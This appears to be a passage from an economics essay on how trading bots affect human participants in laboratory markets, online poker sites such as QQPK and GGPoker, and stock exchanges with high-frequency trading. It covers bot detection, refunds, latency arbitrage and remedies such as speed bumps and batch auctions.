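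Cartlidge and Cliff tested more extreme speeds in seven sessions, using bots that acted either every tenth of a second or every ten seconds. They found that faster bots can make the whole market less efficient, and that when bots were much faster than people could be, bots traded more with bots and people more with people. Hanifan and Cartlidge (2019) report in *Fools Rush In* that faster bots can also reduce people's own efficiency.

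In the betting model, every meeting with a bot cost people money, so they gained from meeting fewer bots. In a Smith market, both sides profit from a trade, and the best partner for a human buyer may be a bot seller. If that bot has already sold to another bot, the buyer has to settle for a worse deal or none. People can therefore be worse off because of bots they never trade with.

### No bot is best in every market

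Simulations without people suggest that a bot's success depends heavily on its competitors. In *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, Snashall and Cliff (2019) ran more than a million simulated sessions with many different mixes of bots. The GDX trading rule routinely beat the AA rule, and the winner depended on how many bots of each kind were in the market. De Luca and Cliff had earlier suggested that AA might be the best published trading rule, partly because it won over 90% of its simulated contests with GDX.

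Reaction time changes the ranking too. Most earlier simulations had given each bot the same number of chances to act, however long its calculations took. When Hanifan and Cartlidge allowed for the computing time each rule needs, AA lost to a simple rule called Shaver. A Shaver buyer bids one penny more than the current best bid, and a Shaver seller asks one penny less than the current best offer, as long as this doesn't cause a loss. Whether being faster helped depended on which rules were competing.

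Cliff and Rollins (2020), in *Methods Matter*, tested an even simpler rule, Giveaway, which always offers its own limit price. A trade at that price earns nothing, but when a new order meets one already waiting, the trade takes place at the waiting order's price. A Giveaway buyer that offers its limit of $1.50 when a seller is asking $1 pays $1 and makes 50 cents. In a simulator that let bots act at the same time, as they do in real markets, Giveaway consistently beat two of the well-known adaptive rules.

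These results make it risky to generalise from the experiments with people. De Luca and Cliff's figures for each rule come from three sessions, each with half people and half bots of one kind. IBM also used equal numbers of people and bots. Neither team varied the bots' share, so their experiments can't show whether people's returns fall steadily as bots spread, which is what happens in the betting model.

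### Knowing that bots are there

Foresight describes an experiment by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt that did include a market without bots. Of its 18 sessions, six had only human traders, six had bots that the people didn't know about, and six had bots that they did know about. The bots used a simple arbitrage strategy, looking for prices that were out of line with each other.

The market was more efficient when people knew about the bots. When they didn't know, it was less efficient than the market with no bots, so the bots' effect depended partly on what people believed. Grossklags and Schmidt warned that results varied considerably from session to session. Efficiency also measures the whole market, and people don't necessarily earn more in a more efficient market, as De Luca and Cliff's sessions with AA showed.

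People may not notice such an effect on themselves. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2023), in *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work*, interviewed eight people who had traded alongside bots. All eight said the bots had not affected what they did, because they knew nothing about how the bots had been trained or behaved.

### When people bring bots into a market

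Chakravorti and colleagues studied whether people and bots together could predict which social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. They ran 12 small prediction markets with 33 graduate students. They had trained the bots on the results of 400 earlier repeat studies, and a bot would trade on a paper only if that paper resembled one from its training.

In five of the 12 markets, the bots made no trades when they were alone. In four of those five, they traded once people had joined. People's trades probably moved the price from its starting point of 50 cents to a level at which some bots would buy.

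The mixed markets were not very accurate. They favoured the right answer in six of 12 cases, and their average error was almost the same as if every price had stayed at 50 cents. The bots alone did slightly worse, but with so few markets the difference could be chance. The students each received $20 for their time and $25 to invest, and earned $42.62 on average. If that includes the $20, they lost an average of nearly 10% of the $25, either to the bots or to the formula that set the prices.

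### Little reason to leave

Participants in the Bristol experiments had little reason to leave. The students received £20 whatever happened and paid no trading fees. The software prevented them from trading at a loss, so the worst they could do was make no profit. A participant outplayed by bots might still earn 87% of the benchmark, while a poker player in the same position would be losing money. These experiments can show that people earn less than bots, but not whether this would make them leave, or whether their leaving would make things worse for those who stayed. To test that, an experimenter would have to let people choose between the market and some other way to earn money, and vary the number of bots.

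*The Interactive Minority Game* (Laureti, Ruch and colleagues, 2003) describes an online game in which one person played against 94 bots and could stop at any time. On each turn, the person and the bots each chose to buy or sell. Those on the less popular side won points, and the rest lost points. Hundreds of people played, and they could choose from five levels of difficulty.

At the three easier levels, the bots based their choices on only the last two to four price moves. People spotted longer patterns and almost always finished first out of 95. At the two harder levels, where most bots had longer memories and the patterns were weaker, most people finished in the bottom half. Bots made up 99% of the players at every level, so their share alone was a poor predictor of how a person would do. At the easiest level, a skilled player raised the bots' average score by exploiting patterns the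 bots could not detect, which reduced the price swings that had been lowering their scores. This result comes from a single run of 1,000 turns, with one of the researchers playing.

People played 16,000 turns at the hardest level and 15,400 at the easiest, so doing badly against bots did not keep everyone away. But they were playing for points, and the count leaves out games of 100 turns or fewer, which would include those of players who gave up early.

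## Online poker: bots that play better than their opponents

Online poker players stake their own money, pay a fee on most pots and can stop whenever they like. Laboratory participants had little to lose by staying, so poker is a better place to look for people driven out by bots. Poker also resembles the betting model more closely than a Smith market does.

### The poker economy

Poker players talk about a "poker economy", in which money flows from recreational players' deposits to everyone else. Recreational players' net losses pay for the site's rake and the regulars' profits. Regulars also win money from one another, but this doesn't increase their total profit as a group.

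The flow of money was already lopsided before strong bots were common. Potter van Loon and colleagues found that accounts in the top tenth in one period were much more likely than others to finish there in the next, and the worst accounts tended to stay near the bottom. In their simulations, skill mattered more than luck once people had played about 1,500 hands. The average account played only 746 hands in a year and lost 49 big blinds, or about 6.6 per 100 hands, so a typical regular had to outplay the table by roughly that much just to cover the rake.

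Tournaments charge an entry fee instead. Izbicki's *Exploiting the sit-and-go* describes small tournaments where the site adds 10% to the price of entry. An average player loses that 10%, while a good one earns a 10–15% profit over thousands of games.

Suppose a site has 10 regulars and 90 recreational players who each lose $100 a month. Ten bots then join and play exactly as well as the regulars. The bots also play against the regulars, which adds to the rake.

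| Each month | Without bots | With ten bots |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational players' losses | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Rake | $6,000 | $7,500 |
| Profit for the ten regulars | $3,000 | $750 |
| Profit for the ten bots | | $750 |

Each regular's income falls from $300 a month to $75, although the recreational players lose no more than before. Many recreational players play until a fixed budget runs out, and it runs out sooner if bots increase the share of each stake that they lose. In the earlier example with three groups of players, the bots' arrival raised recreational losses from 6% to 8.67% of stakes, so a $100 budget would pay for about 30% less play. Some people would then stop enjoying the game, even though their monthly loss had not changed.

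Casual players would find it hard to tell that bots were responsible for their losses. Suppose luck typically moves a player's result by 90 big blinds in either direction over 100 hands. Over 746 hands, luck would move the result by about 250 big blinds, while bots that cost the player an extra 3 big blinds per 100 hands would add only 22 to the loss. Regulars are more likely to notice because they play far more hands, and most of the players who search for bots and complain about them are regulars.

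### Bot Farm Corporation

Players worried about bots long before the bots played well. Kushner's *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot* describes WinHoldEm, an early program that anyone could buy and leave to play unattended. Its team mode let users at the same table collude. Poker sites told the public that automated play was not a major problem, while quietly looking for suspicious accounts and closing them.

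In 2007, a University of Alberta program called Polaris played two professionals at limit hold'em, a kind of poker with fixed bet sizes. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the professionals finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands. That margin was too small to show any difference in skill. Polaris beat a team of professionals the following year. Bots took longer to beat professionals at no-limit poker, where players can bet as much as they have. Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots* dates the landmark win to 2017, when Carnegie Mellon's Libratus took $1,766,250 in chips from four professionals.

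By then, strong bots had been playing for real money for years. Bloomberg traced many of them to a group of Russian students who were good at mathematics and poker. They called their program "the brain". In 2012 and 2013, it beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and Alberta in an international computer poker contest. Those wins didn't prove it could beat the best professionals, but a bot can make money without doing that if it beats its average opponent by more than the rake.

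At first, the students and a few friends ran the bots themselves, day and night, so they could play thousands of games a day instead of a few hundred. Then they let other people set up bot farms in return for a share of the winnings. Poker players came to know the enterprise as Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp. Customers complained to the sites that they kept losing to opponents who played like robots, and the sites began using technology to find and remove bots. The group eventually gave up the franchise and sold the bot to anyone who wanted it.

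The change probably affected how far the bots spread. In the betting model, each new bot lowers the return of all the others. A group that takes a share of its partners' winnings has some reason to limit the number of bots, but a group that sells the software outright has already been paid, and it is the buyers who lose money when there are too many.

BF Corp's founders later started Deeplay, which sells bots to poker sites. Some private clubs use these "liquidity bots" to keep tables busy at quiet hours. Deeplay says on its website that they keep games balanced and comfortable for customers. The founders told Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel that they now wanted to be part of the solution. One of them blamed "a capitalism game" that they had not created.

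When a liquidity bot wins, the customer doesn't know who receives the money. A club that shares in its bots' winnings earns from its customers through both the rake and the bots. It could avoid this conflict of interest by running bots that only break even and labelling them, although customers might not want to play against labelled bots.

### Did players leave?

David Gura, who presents Bloomberg's podcast, says players were "leaving in droves" as bots spread, but he gives no figures. Chellel goes less far, saying that customers complained, sites feared for their business, and Morgan Stanley analysts called bots an existential problem for poker. Chellel also estimates that poker sites still take about $3 billion a year, from perhaps $100 billion or more in bets, so many people evidently kept playing.

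Online poker has had other troubles besides bots. In April 2011, a year before BF Corp's first contest win, American prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, and all three sites stopped offering real-money games to Americans. Human opponents have also become tougher, partly because regulars study with solvers, programs that calculate near-optimal play. Patrickson notes that sites allow this between sessions. Since 2018, American states have been free to legalise sports betting, which competes for the same recreational money.

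Each of these causes should leave a different pattern in a site's records:

| Cause | Recreational players' losses per hand | Where and when people leave |
|---|---|---|
| A new law | Little change | In one country, from a known date |
| Tougher human play | Rise | On most sites, over several years |
| Rival forms of gambling | Little change at first | Recreational players first, wherever the rival is available |
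| Bots | Rise | On the sites and at the stakes where bots are common |

Regulars' profits would fall in all four cases, so their complaints are weak evidence about the cause. Bots and tougher human play are the hardest causes to separate, because both raise recreational players' losses and a strong bot looks much like a well-trained regular to the person losing to it.

Traffic and revenue figures wouldn't settle the matter either, because bots occupy seats and pay rake too. A site could lose half its human players while both figures rose, much as Papaya's revenue grew while bots filled its tournaments. And because clubs brought in bots to fill empty tables, a site with many bots and few people may have lost the people first. The best measure would be deposits from customers with verified identities, compared between games with many bots and games with few. Without that data, "in droves" is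 a plausible guess about the scale of a real problem.

### QQPK: bots in most of the seats

The poker site QQPK, also known as QQPoker, shows how many seats bots can fill. Card Player's *QQPK Poker Review for 2026*, a promotional review, says the site has operated in Asia since late 2024. It recommends the site for the "softest online games in Asia", meaning the weakest opponents, and mentions cashback of up to 60%. The site has a licence from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros.

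In October 2026, an anonymous analyst who posts as MTT Database Review examined three months of QQPK tournaments. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) describes the findings, based on a report by the sports outlet Deadspin. The analyst collected 3.78 million hand histories, which record every action in a hand. Each hand had about six players, giving 24 million player-hands. The analyst attributed 17.5 million of these, or 73%, to about 12,000 bot accounts.

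If bots were spread evenly across the tables, a person with five opponents would usually have faced three or four bots, and would have faced none in only about one hand in 700. The bot accounts played an average of roughly 1,500 hands each in the sample over the three months, or about 16 a day, so a test for superhuman activity, like the one Bitquery used on Polymarket, could have missed most of them.

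The analyst identified the accounts by applying a set of filters to the records. The analyst then tested the filters on a similarly large database of PokerStars tournaments, where they matched nobody. Looser filters also matched nobody, and much looser ones matched three players, all of whom looked like ordinary recreational players.

This check makes it unlikely that the filters simply catch normal tournament players. It doesn't rule out some peculiarity of QQPK's app or customers that makes people there look alike, but such a peculiarity would hardly explain why hundreds of the flagged accounts also had names built from identical templates. The analyst published 11,469 of the account names so others could check the work. The PokerStars result is not evidence that PokerStars has no bots, because the filters would miss bots that play differently from QQPK's.

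Members of the poker forum Two Plus Two had already carried out a separate investigation, and QQPK had made its own count.

| Who counted | Records | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Two Plus Two members | 4.18 million hand histories, July to October 2026 | 2,587 flagged |
| MTT Database Review | 3.78 million hand histories over three months | About 12,000 identified as bots |
| QQPK | The site's own servers | 724 banned |

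The forum members and the analyst had similar amounts of data, so their counts probably differ mainly because they defined a suspicious account differently. The forum members said they had no proof that the operator was involved, and they asked for an independent security review. QQPK had the most complete records and reported the lowest count, although it banned the 724 accounts three days before the analyst's findings came out.

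QQPK did not deny that bots had played on the site. It promised $300,000 in compensation and a fuller report on 17 October that would repeat the analysis on its own records. The compensation comes to a little under five cents for each hand that people played in the analyst's sample. In November, QQPK's name was still on a live tournament in North Cyprus with a first prize of $450,000, according to PokerNews' *Alin Ivan Wins the $3k QQPK Genesis For $450,000* (2026).

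Under the betting model, the bots' share of hands gives a rough estimate of how much people lost to them. Bots in the model break even when their share is 1 − f/e, where f is the fee and e is their edge, so a share of 73% implies an edge of 3.7 times the fee. With a 10% tournament fee like the one Izbicki describes, the edge would be 37%, which seems too high because Izbicki's good player has an edge of only 20–25% before the fee. But 60% cashback would reduce the bots' fee to 4%, and they could then break even with an edge of 15%. People would lose about 15% of what they staked with the same cashback and about 21% without it.

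QQPK's real fees may be different, and few accounts may have earned the full cashback. The bots may also have had other advantages. For example, bots with the same owner could share information about their cards when they sat at the same table, and win more without being better players. Still, the calculation suggests that generous cashback for every account can help bots fill a site.

### Bans and refunds

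All the large sites forbid bots. Many also forbid real-time assistance, in which a person clicks the buttons but follows advice from software. Patrickson quotes GGPoker's rule that a player's decisions "must be made solely by you". For opponents, playing against a person who follows such advice may be little different from playing against a bot.

A ban works like the bot-only cost in the betting model if the site also confiscates the money in the account. With a 2% fee and an edge of 5%, bots filled 60% of that market and people lost 5%. Suppose the site catches each bot after it has staked $10,000 and confiscates $300. That costs the bots' owners 3% of stakes, which is enough to keep bots out, and people then lose only the 2% fee. If the site catches each bot only after it has staked $20,000 but still confiscates $300, the cost falls to 1.5%, bots return to 30% of the market and people lose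 3.5%. Letting owners withdraw their winnings early also increases people's losses, because it leaves less to confiscate.

Confiscated money can also pay for refunds. In 2019, players at Americas Cardroom (ACR) voted on a policy for compensating the victims of bots. The site then published a list naming eight accounts it had disabled, the players who received refunds, and the amounts (ACR Rep, 2019, *Important annoucnement from WPN*). The list let players see whether the site had missed anyone.

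Another site, WPT Global, offered much less to a player who had investigated bots there. Brzozowski (2025) describes how a forum user called bob19123 spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bots. The site banned many of them and paid the user about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500 in total, but did not refund the user's losses. Its representative said refunds typically take more than three months. A recreational player who has already left may never learn that a refund is due.

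Outside investigators can also accuse innocent people. According to the blog of the app maker Pokerrrr, after a report named 368 suspicious players at ACR, the site's chief executive, Phil Nagy, said it had already reviewed all of them and cleared more than half. But a site has an interest in clearing players, because bots pay rake and news about bots drives customers away. An independent reviewer with access to the site's records would be more convincing than either side.

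### Changing who plays whom

Sites can also protect recreational players without detecting bots. Some, including Bovada, hide players' names at the table, which stops regulars and bots from keeping records on weak players and following them from game to game. But it also stops players from recognising an opponent they suspect. At QQPK, investigators relied on following accounts from one hand to the next and comparing their names, which anonymous tables would have made much harder.

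Another method is to give larger rewards to players who lose. Ordinary cashback doesn't help people in the betting model. If the site returns half of its 2% fee to everyone, bots spread from 60% to 80% of the market, and people still lose 5%. If it returns the same amount only to people, bots stay at 60% and the human loss falls to 4%. A site that can't identify bots might use losing as a rough sign that an account belongs to a person. This sign is unreliable because when bots only break even on average, many of them will have lost money too. The method also takes rewards away from the human regulars who win.

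BF Corp's founders favour matching players by skill. Chellel compares their plan to a tennis club, where new members start in a lower league. An algorithm would match each customer with opponents who play similarly, and the system would favour newcomers and people who play for fun. In the example with three groups, recreational players who met only each other would lose just the 2% fee. Regulars would also lose 2%, since they would have nobody weaker to play, and most would presumably leave. Brokers similarly separate small investors from faster traders when they handle retail share orders.

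Skill matching requires customers to trust whoever runs it. A strong player could lose on purpose to get into an easier group, so the site has to watch for that. A site that supplies bots and also chooses each customer's opponents can influence how much that customer wins. Papaya went further and used tailored bots to fix results. Skill matching is much milder, but customers can't tell the two apart.

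### GGPoker's ban on third-party software

Outside investigators depend on tracking software, which stores hand histories and calculates statistics for each player. On 15 October 2026, days after QQPK's bans, GGPoker told players to close all such software before playing. Patrickson's *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban* lists five products named in the announcement, including the trackers PokerTracker 4, Holdem Manager 3 and Hand2Note. The ban also covers any other poker software or automation tool.

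GGPoker was responding to a different kind of cheating. Attackers had hidden malware in two poker tools and used it to see players' screens, including their private cards. About 30 high-stakes players are known to have been targeted (Sofen, 2026, *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*). One of the tools was Jurojin, which arranges tables on the screen and provides keyboard shortcuts. Any program that runs beside the game might read its data or click its buttons, so GGPoker had a good reason to restrict all such programs.

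Reports differ on how much the ban changed. PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) describes it as ending the use of heads-up displays, which show statistics about each opponent during play. Patrickson replies that GGPoker had never allowed any such display except its own, and that the real change was to trackers and table managers. According to USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026), GGPoker set 1 December as the date to start scanning for banned software, and players who ignore its warnings risk being suspended or banned.

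Recreational players may gain from the ban because it narrows the regulars' edge. Regulars use tracker statistics to find weak opponents and exploit their habits, while few recreational players use trackers.

It also makes cheating harder for outsiders to find. Mullan reports Deadspin's argument that few people besides the operators can now examine the data. Both QQPK investigations used hand histories from outside the company. In the malware case, the poker coach Patrick Howard identified the player at the centre of the scandal by reviewing 32,780 hands. GGPoker could keep these checks possible without allowing software to run during play, for example by releasing hand histories to independent researchers after a delay.

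GGPoker has added its own check, Win-Rate Anomaly Detection. Mitchell (2026), in *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players*, says it searches for accounts with unusually high win rates. Patrickson adds that it looks for players who are right far too often about cards they shouldn't be able to see. This is a sensible way to catch someone who is reading an opponent's screen, but it is much less likely to catch a bot that plays fairly well and sees only its own cards. A bot that breaks even at the table and profits from cashback would have an ordinary win rate.

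## Stock exchanges: how fast traders replaced human market makers

Poker bots win money from the other players at the table. On stock exchanges, bots replaced market makers, the professionals whose job was to trade with everyone else. Market makers earned the spread, the difference between their buying and selling prices, so other people could gain when cheaper programs replaced them.

### The end of the trading floor

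Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to have a specialist, a person the exchange appointed to keep trading orderly and be ready to buy or sell at any time. Dealers did a similar job on NASDAQ, its main American rival. Outside investors often reached the NYSE floor through brokers. For example, a pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM could hire a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time through the day, to avoid pushing up the price (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*). A program can now split the order in the same way for less money.

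Between January 1999 and May 2007, the specialists' share of NYSE trading fell from about 16% to 2.5%, according to figures cited by Gerig and Michayluk. The whole floor's share, including brokers, fell from about 52% to 8%. The consultancy TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading grew from 21% of the American market in 2005 to 61% in 2009. The legal and finance scholars Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2015) wrote, "Gone are the dealers on NASDAQ and the specialists at the NYSE." By then high-frequency traders posted most of the quotes, and a company's shares could trade on as many as 60 competing venues.

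European estimates of the share are lower and depend on what is counted. In large Swedish stocks, high-frequency firms made around 30% of the trading volume but sent more than 80% of the orders, according to research cited in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017). Fast market makers cancel and replace their orders whenever prices move. A NASDAQ executive said in 2007 that some customers had gone from one order per trade to as many as 50. All these figures leave out slower algorithms, such as those that split up a pension fund's order, so the share of trading by all bots is higher.

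### Why programs could quote better prices

One advantage programs had over a specialist was that they could watch many shares at once. Specialists also looked at related shares, but they couldn't follow hundreds of them. In Gerig and Michayluk's model, this advantage left the human market maker with only the riskier trades. By their formula, the human handles between a quarter and a half of the trades in any market with two related shares. That fraction would be smaller with more shares, because the human can compete for an order only when all the related orders are in the same direction.

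The programs' other advantage was that they could keep their prices up to date. Hendershott and colleagues explain this with a small model, illustrated here with invented numbers. A share is worth $50, and two pieces of news will each move its value up or down by 10 cents. A buyer and a seller who both know the news then arrive. Each has a reason to trade besides the news and will accept a price up to 6 cents worse than the share's value.

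Finding out the first piece of news would take a human maker 4 cents' worth of time and attention. A price revised to reflect that news would attract a customer only half the time, so each trade would have to earn 8 cents, but customers will give up only 6. The human therefore leaves the original prices in place, $49.80 to buy and $50.20 to sell, which are far enough apart to be safe if both pieces of news point the same way. If the two pieces of news point in opposite directions, nobody trades.

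A program that reads the first piece of news at no cost can raise its buying price to $49.94 if the news is good. If the second piece of news is then bad, the share is worth $50 again and the seller accepts the program's price. Trades now happen every time instead of half the time, and the gap between the buying and selling prices narrows from 40 cents to 26.

Whenever the news reverses, the program makes 6 cents, equal to the seller's entire benefit from trading. It can charge that much only because it has no competitor. A second program would push the buying price up towards $50.

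### New York automates its quotes

A change at the NYSE in 2003 let Hendershott and colleagues test the effect of trading programs. Specialists had been responsible for publishing the best prices, and their clerks typed these in by hand and barely kept up. New software called autoquote then began publishing the best prices whenever the order book changed. They kept their other privileges, but trading programs now received current prices soon enough to compete with the specialists.

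The exchange introduced autoquote in stages. Six large stocks switched on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest had switched by 27 May. This let *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (*Journal of Finance*, 2011) compare stocks that had autoquote with stocks that did not yet have it on the same day. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because share prices rose that spring for other reasons. The figures here come from the study's 2008 draft, which covers 1,082 stocks.

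Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks, which suggests programs were responding to the change. In the largest fifth of stocks, the quoted spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or roughly a tenth. The cost takers actually paid fell less, by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 order.

Hendershott and colleagues also estimated how the gain was divided. They measured automated trading by the number of messages for each dollar traded. In the largest stocks, one step up on this measure had the following effects:

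| | Change, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Makers' losses to better-informed traders | −0.53 |
| Makers' revenue after those losses | +0.35 |
| Cost to takers | −0.18 |

Makers kept about two-thirds of the saving. In the earlier formula for an uninformed trader's cost (m/2 + k), m fell and k rose. The researchers had expected competition among programs to lower k. They suggest that the best programs had few rivals at first because they took time and money to build. The specialists probably didn't get the extra revenue, since their share of trading in the largest stocks fell.

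A change that narrowed the quoted spread by 10% also reduced the number of shares on offer at the best price by about 4%. The researchers calculated that even investors with large orders still benefited overall. They found no clear effect in smaller stocks. Most of those made the switch on the same day, at the end, which left little to compare, and programs may have traded them less.

### Latency arbitrage

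Speed helps market makers keep their own prices up to date, but it also lets traders exploit other makers' outdated prices. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced this problem to the way exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Somebody is therefore always first, even if everyone learns the news at the same moment.

Suppose five equally fast firms trade a share worth $10. One of them, the market maker, offers to buy at $9.98 and sell at $10.02. The other four wait for those prices to go out of date.

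1. The price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago. All five firms can work out at once that the share is now worth $10.10.
2. The maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at $10.02. The other four send orders to buy at that price.
3. All five messages reach the exchange within a few millionths of a second, and the exchange deals with whichever arrived first.
4. One time in five, the maker cancels in time. Otherwise a rival buys for $10.02 a share worth $10.10, and gains 8 cents at the maker's expense.

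The maker loses an average of 6.4 cents per jump in this way and must recover that from ordinary customers. Each customer pays 2 cents, half the spread. If four customers trade between jumps, the maker collects 8 cents and keeps 1.6. Each of the four rivals also makes an average of 1.6 cents per jump, because it wins 8 cents one time in five. No firm would gain by changing roles, so the spread stays at 4 cents.

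Customers pay for all of this through the spread. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the spread covers the market maker's losses to traders who know more. Here the spread is four cents even though no one knows more than anyone else, and it doesn't shrink when the firms get faster. If all five buy better equipment, each still wins one race in five, but any firm that doesn't buy it loses every race. They can all end up spending their 1.6 cents on speed.

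A human maker who quotes the same prices would lose every race. The human would collect 8 cents from customers and lose 8 cents to snipers at each jump, leaving nothing for wages. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) shows that, in the model, a slow maker always just breaks even at the spread where fast firms are equally happy to make or to snipe. A slow maker with no other costs could stay in business. But a human who needs half a cent per trade to live on would have to quote 2.4 cents away from the share's value, and customers would go to the firm quoting 2 cents, which is why slow human makers are the first to leave.

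The spread in this example doesn't widen when human market makers leave, since fast firms were already setting it. It would widen if customers left. With two customers between jumps instead of four, each would have to cover more of the sniping losses, and the spread would grow from 4 cents to 6.7 cents. That can drive out more customers, whereas the exit of some human market makers doesn't push out others in this way. Brokers who send small investors' orders away from the exchange could also widen the spread for the customers left there.

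### Counting races in London

Ordinary market data doesn't show these races, because an order that arrives too late never appears in the order book, but exchanges keep a record of the failed messages. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get this record from the London Stock Exchange, and Aquilina and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015.

They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same price in the same stock at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The participants could all be trying to trade, or some could be trying to cancel. The results for the 100 largest companies, and for the firms racing, were as follows:

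| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per stock | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of winning | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |

The races were so close that in about 4% of them the winning message reached the exchange after a losing one, and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade showed a loss when valued one second later.

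These small prizes came to about 0.5 basis points of the value traded outside races. Takers paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. On a £10,000 purchase, that is about 50p out of £3. Makers, including the fastest firms, lost money on trades in races and made a modest profit on other trades. This supports the idea that other customers were covering the makers' losses.

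Slower market makers were still active in 2015. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the orders that racers took, but took only 20% themselves, so money was flowing from them to the fastest firms. Most of these slower firms were probably using algorithms too. A firm could be slow in this market by being a few thousandths of a second behind, a delay no human could notice.

The researchers estimate that the prizes from races in share trading total around $5 billion a year worldwide. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race, and it is a large extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange. The share of trading volume in races also depends on this definition, rising from 22% to 44% under the broadest one.

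### Who gets the profits, and from whom

Baron and colleagues followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. Regulators' records identified the firm behind each trade, so the researchers could rank firms by reaction speed and compare their earnings. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 millionths of a second to about 10 over the five years.

A firm's revenue depended more on how its speed ranked against other firms than on its actual speed. The median firm took in about 7,000 kronor a day, while a firm near the top of the range took in about 61,000. The fastest firms got to more of the trading opportunities but didn't make more on each krona traded. There is also evidence that speed caused the higher revenue. The Stockholm exchange twice sold faster connections to its computers, and firms that moved up the speed ranking as a result earned more.

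New firms entered the market during the five years, but the leading firms' share of revenue didn't decline. The new firms tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave, under the same pressure that had driven out human market makers.

*The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) examines who lost money to high-frequency traders, using records of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. High-frequency traders made more than $23 million from these futures in August 2010. Most of this money came from a group the researchers call opportunistic traders. The rest came from institutions such as funds, from small traders and from slower market makers.

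Futures are zero-sum before fees, so every dollar that fast traders made came from someone else in that market. But the losers wouldn't necessarily have been better off without fast traders. A fund that loses 1 cent a contract to a bot is still ahead if a human market maker would have charged it 2 cents. Profit records don't show what the fund would otherwise have paid, so they aren't enough to tell whether fast traders left it better or worse off.

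### An arms race inside a cheaper market

Economic theories disagree about whether fast traders help or harm markets. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) contrasts the two views. In work by Jovanovic and Menkveld, fast market makers are less often caught with out-of-date prices and so are more willing to trade, whereas Biais and Budish and their colleagues model wasteful competition. Aquilina and colleagues open with blunter claims from the public debate. The writer Michael Lewis called the market "rigged", and a lobbyist for high-frequency traders replied that widespread latency arbitrage is "a myth".

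The two sides are comparing today's market with different alternatives. Trading is much cheaper than it was before computers replaced the floor, and the autoquote study gives good reason to think that programs caused some of the improvement. But investors still pay about a fifth more than they would in a market with the same programs and no races.

The timing of the fall in trading costs supports the critics of the arms race. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of it took place between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms later competed over millionths and even billionths of a second. It is hard to see what investors gained from that spending, since a market maker that reacts in 10 millionths of a second is no more useful to a pension fund than one that takes 60.

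The tax is tiny for a household. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares once a year loses about 50p to it, and Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary savers needn't worry. A fund that trades £10 billion a year would lose £500,000, shared among its members, but that is still only 0.005% of what the fund trades.

A specialist was supposed to keep trading even in bad moments, while a firm that makes markets voluntarily can switch its programs off. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Aldridge cites research which found that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse as offers to trade disappeared. Anyone who sold at the bottom could have lost more in a moment than narrower spreads had saved them over many years. Human specialists might not have coped any better, and the average cost of trading in normal times can't show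 whether they would have.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges could end the races without banning fast traders. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) describes two ways to do this. One is an asymmetric speed bump, which delays only the orders that might hit an out-of-date price. In the example with five firms, delaying the four buyers by a thousandth of a second would let the maker cancel in time, every time. The maker would no longer need to recover 6.4 cents per jump, so competition could narrow the spread.

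A delay of a thousandth of a second would not help a human market maker, who needs far longer than that to notice news. IEX, an American exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. Because this delay applies equally to everyone, it doesn't change who arrives first, so it protects only orders whose prices the exchange itself updates during the delay.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A maker would usually have time to cancel an outdated offer. If it didn't, the four rivals in the example would bid for the same share in the same auction. Arriving first would no longer help, so they would have to outbid one another, raising the price from $10.02 to about $10.10. Even a human who had missed the news would sell at roughly the right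 price, as long as at least two buyers had seen it.

Batching might also prevent some markets from collapsing. Aldridge cites a 1992 model by Madhavan in which pooling orders lets trade continue even when there are enough informed traders to shut down a continuous market.

Exchanges have had little reason to switch from continuous trading, which all 13 American stock exchanges were using in early 2019 (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019, *Will the Market Fix the Market?*). They sell fast traders the data feeds and the space beside the exchanges' computers that the race for speed requires, so they would lose business if it ended. Several venues, including the London Metal Exchange and the Chicago Stock Exchange, have proposed speed bumps, but regulators have not agreed on a general policy.

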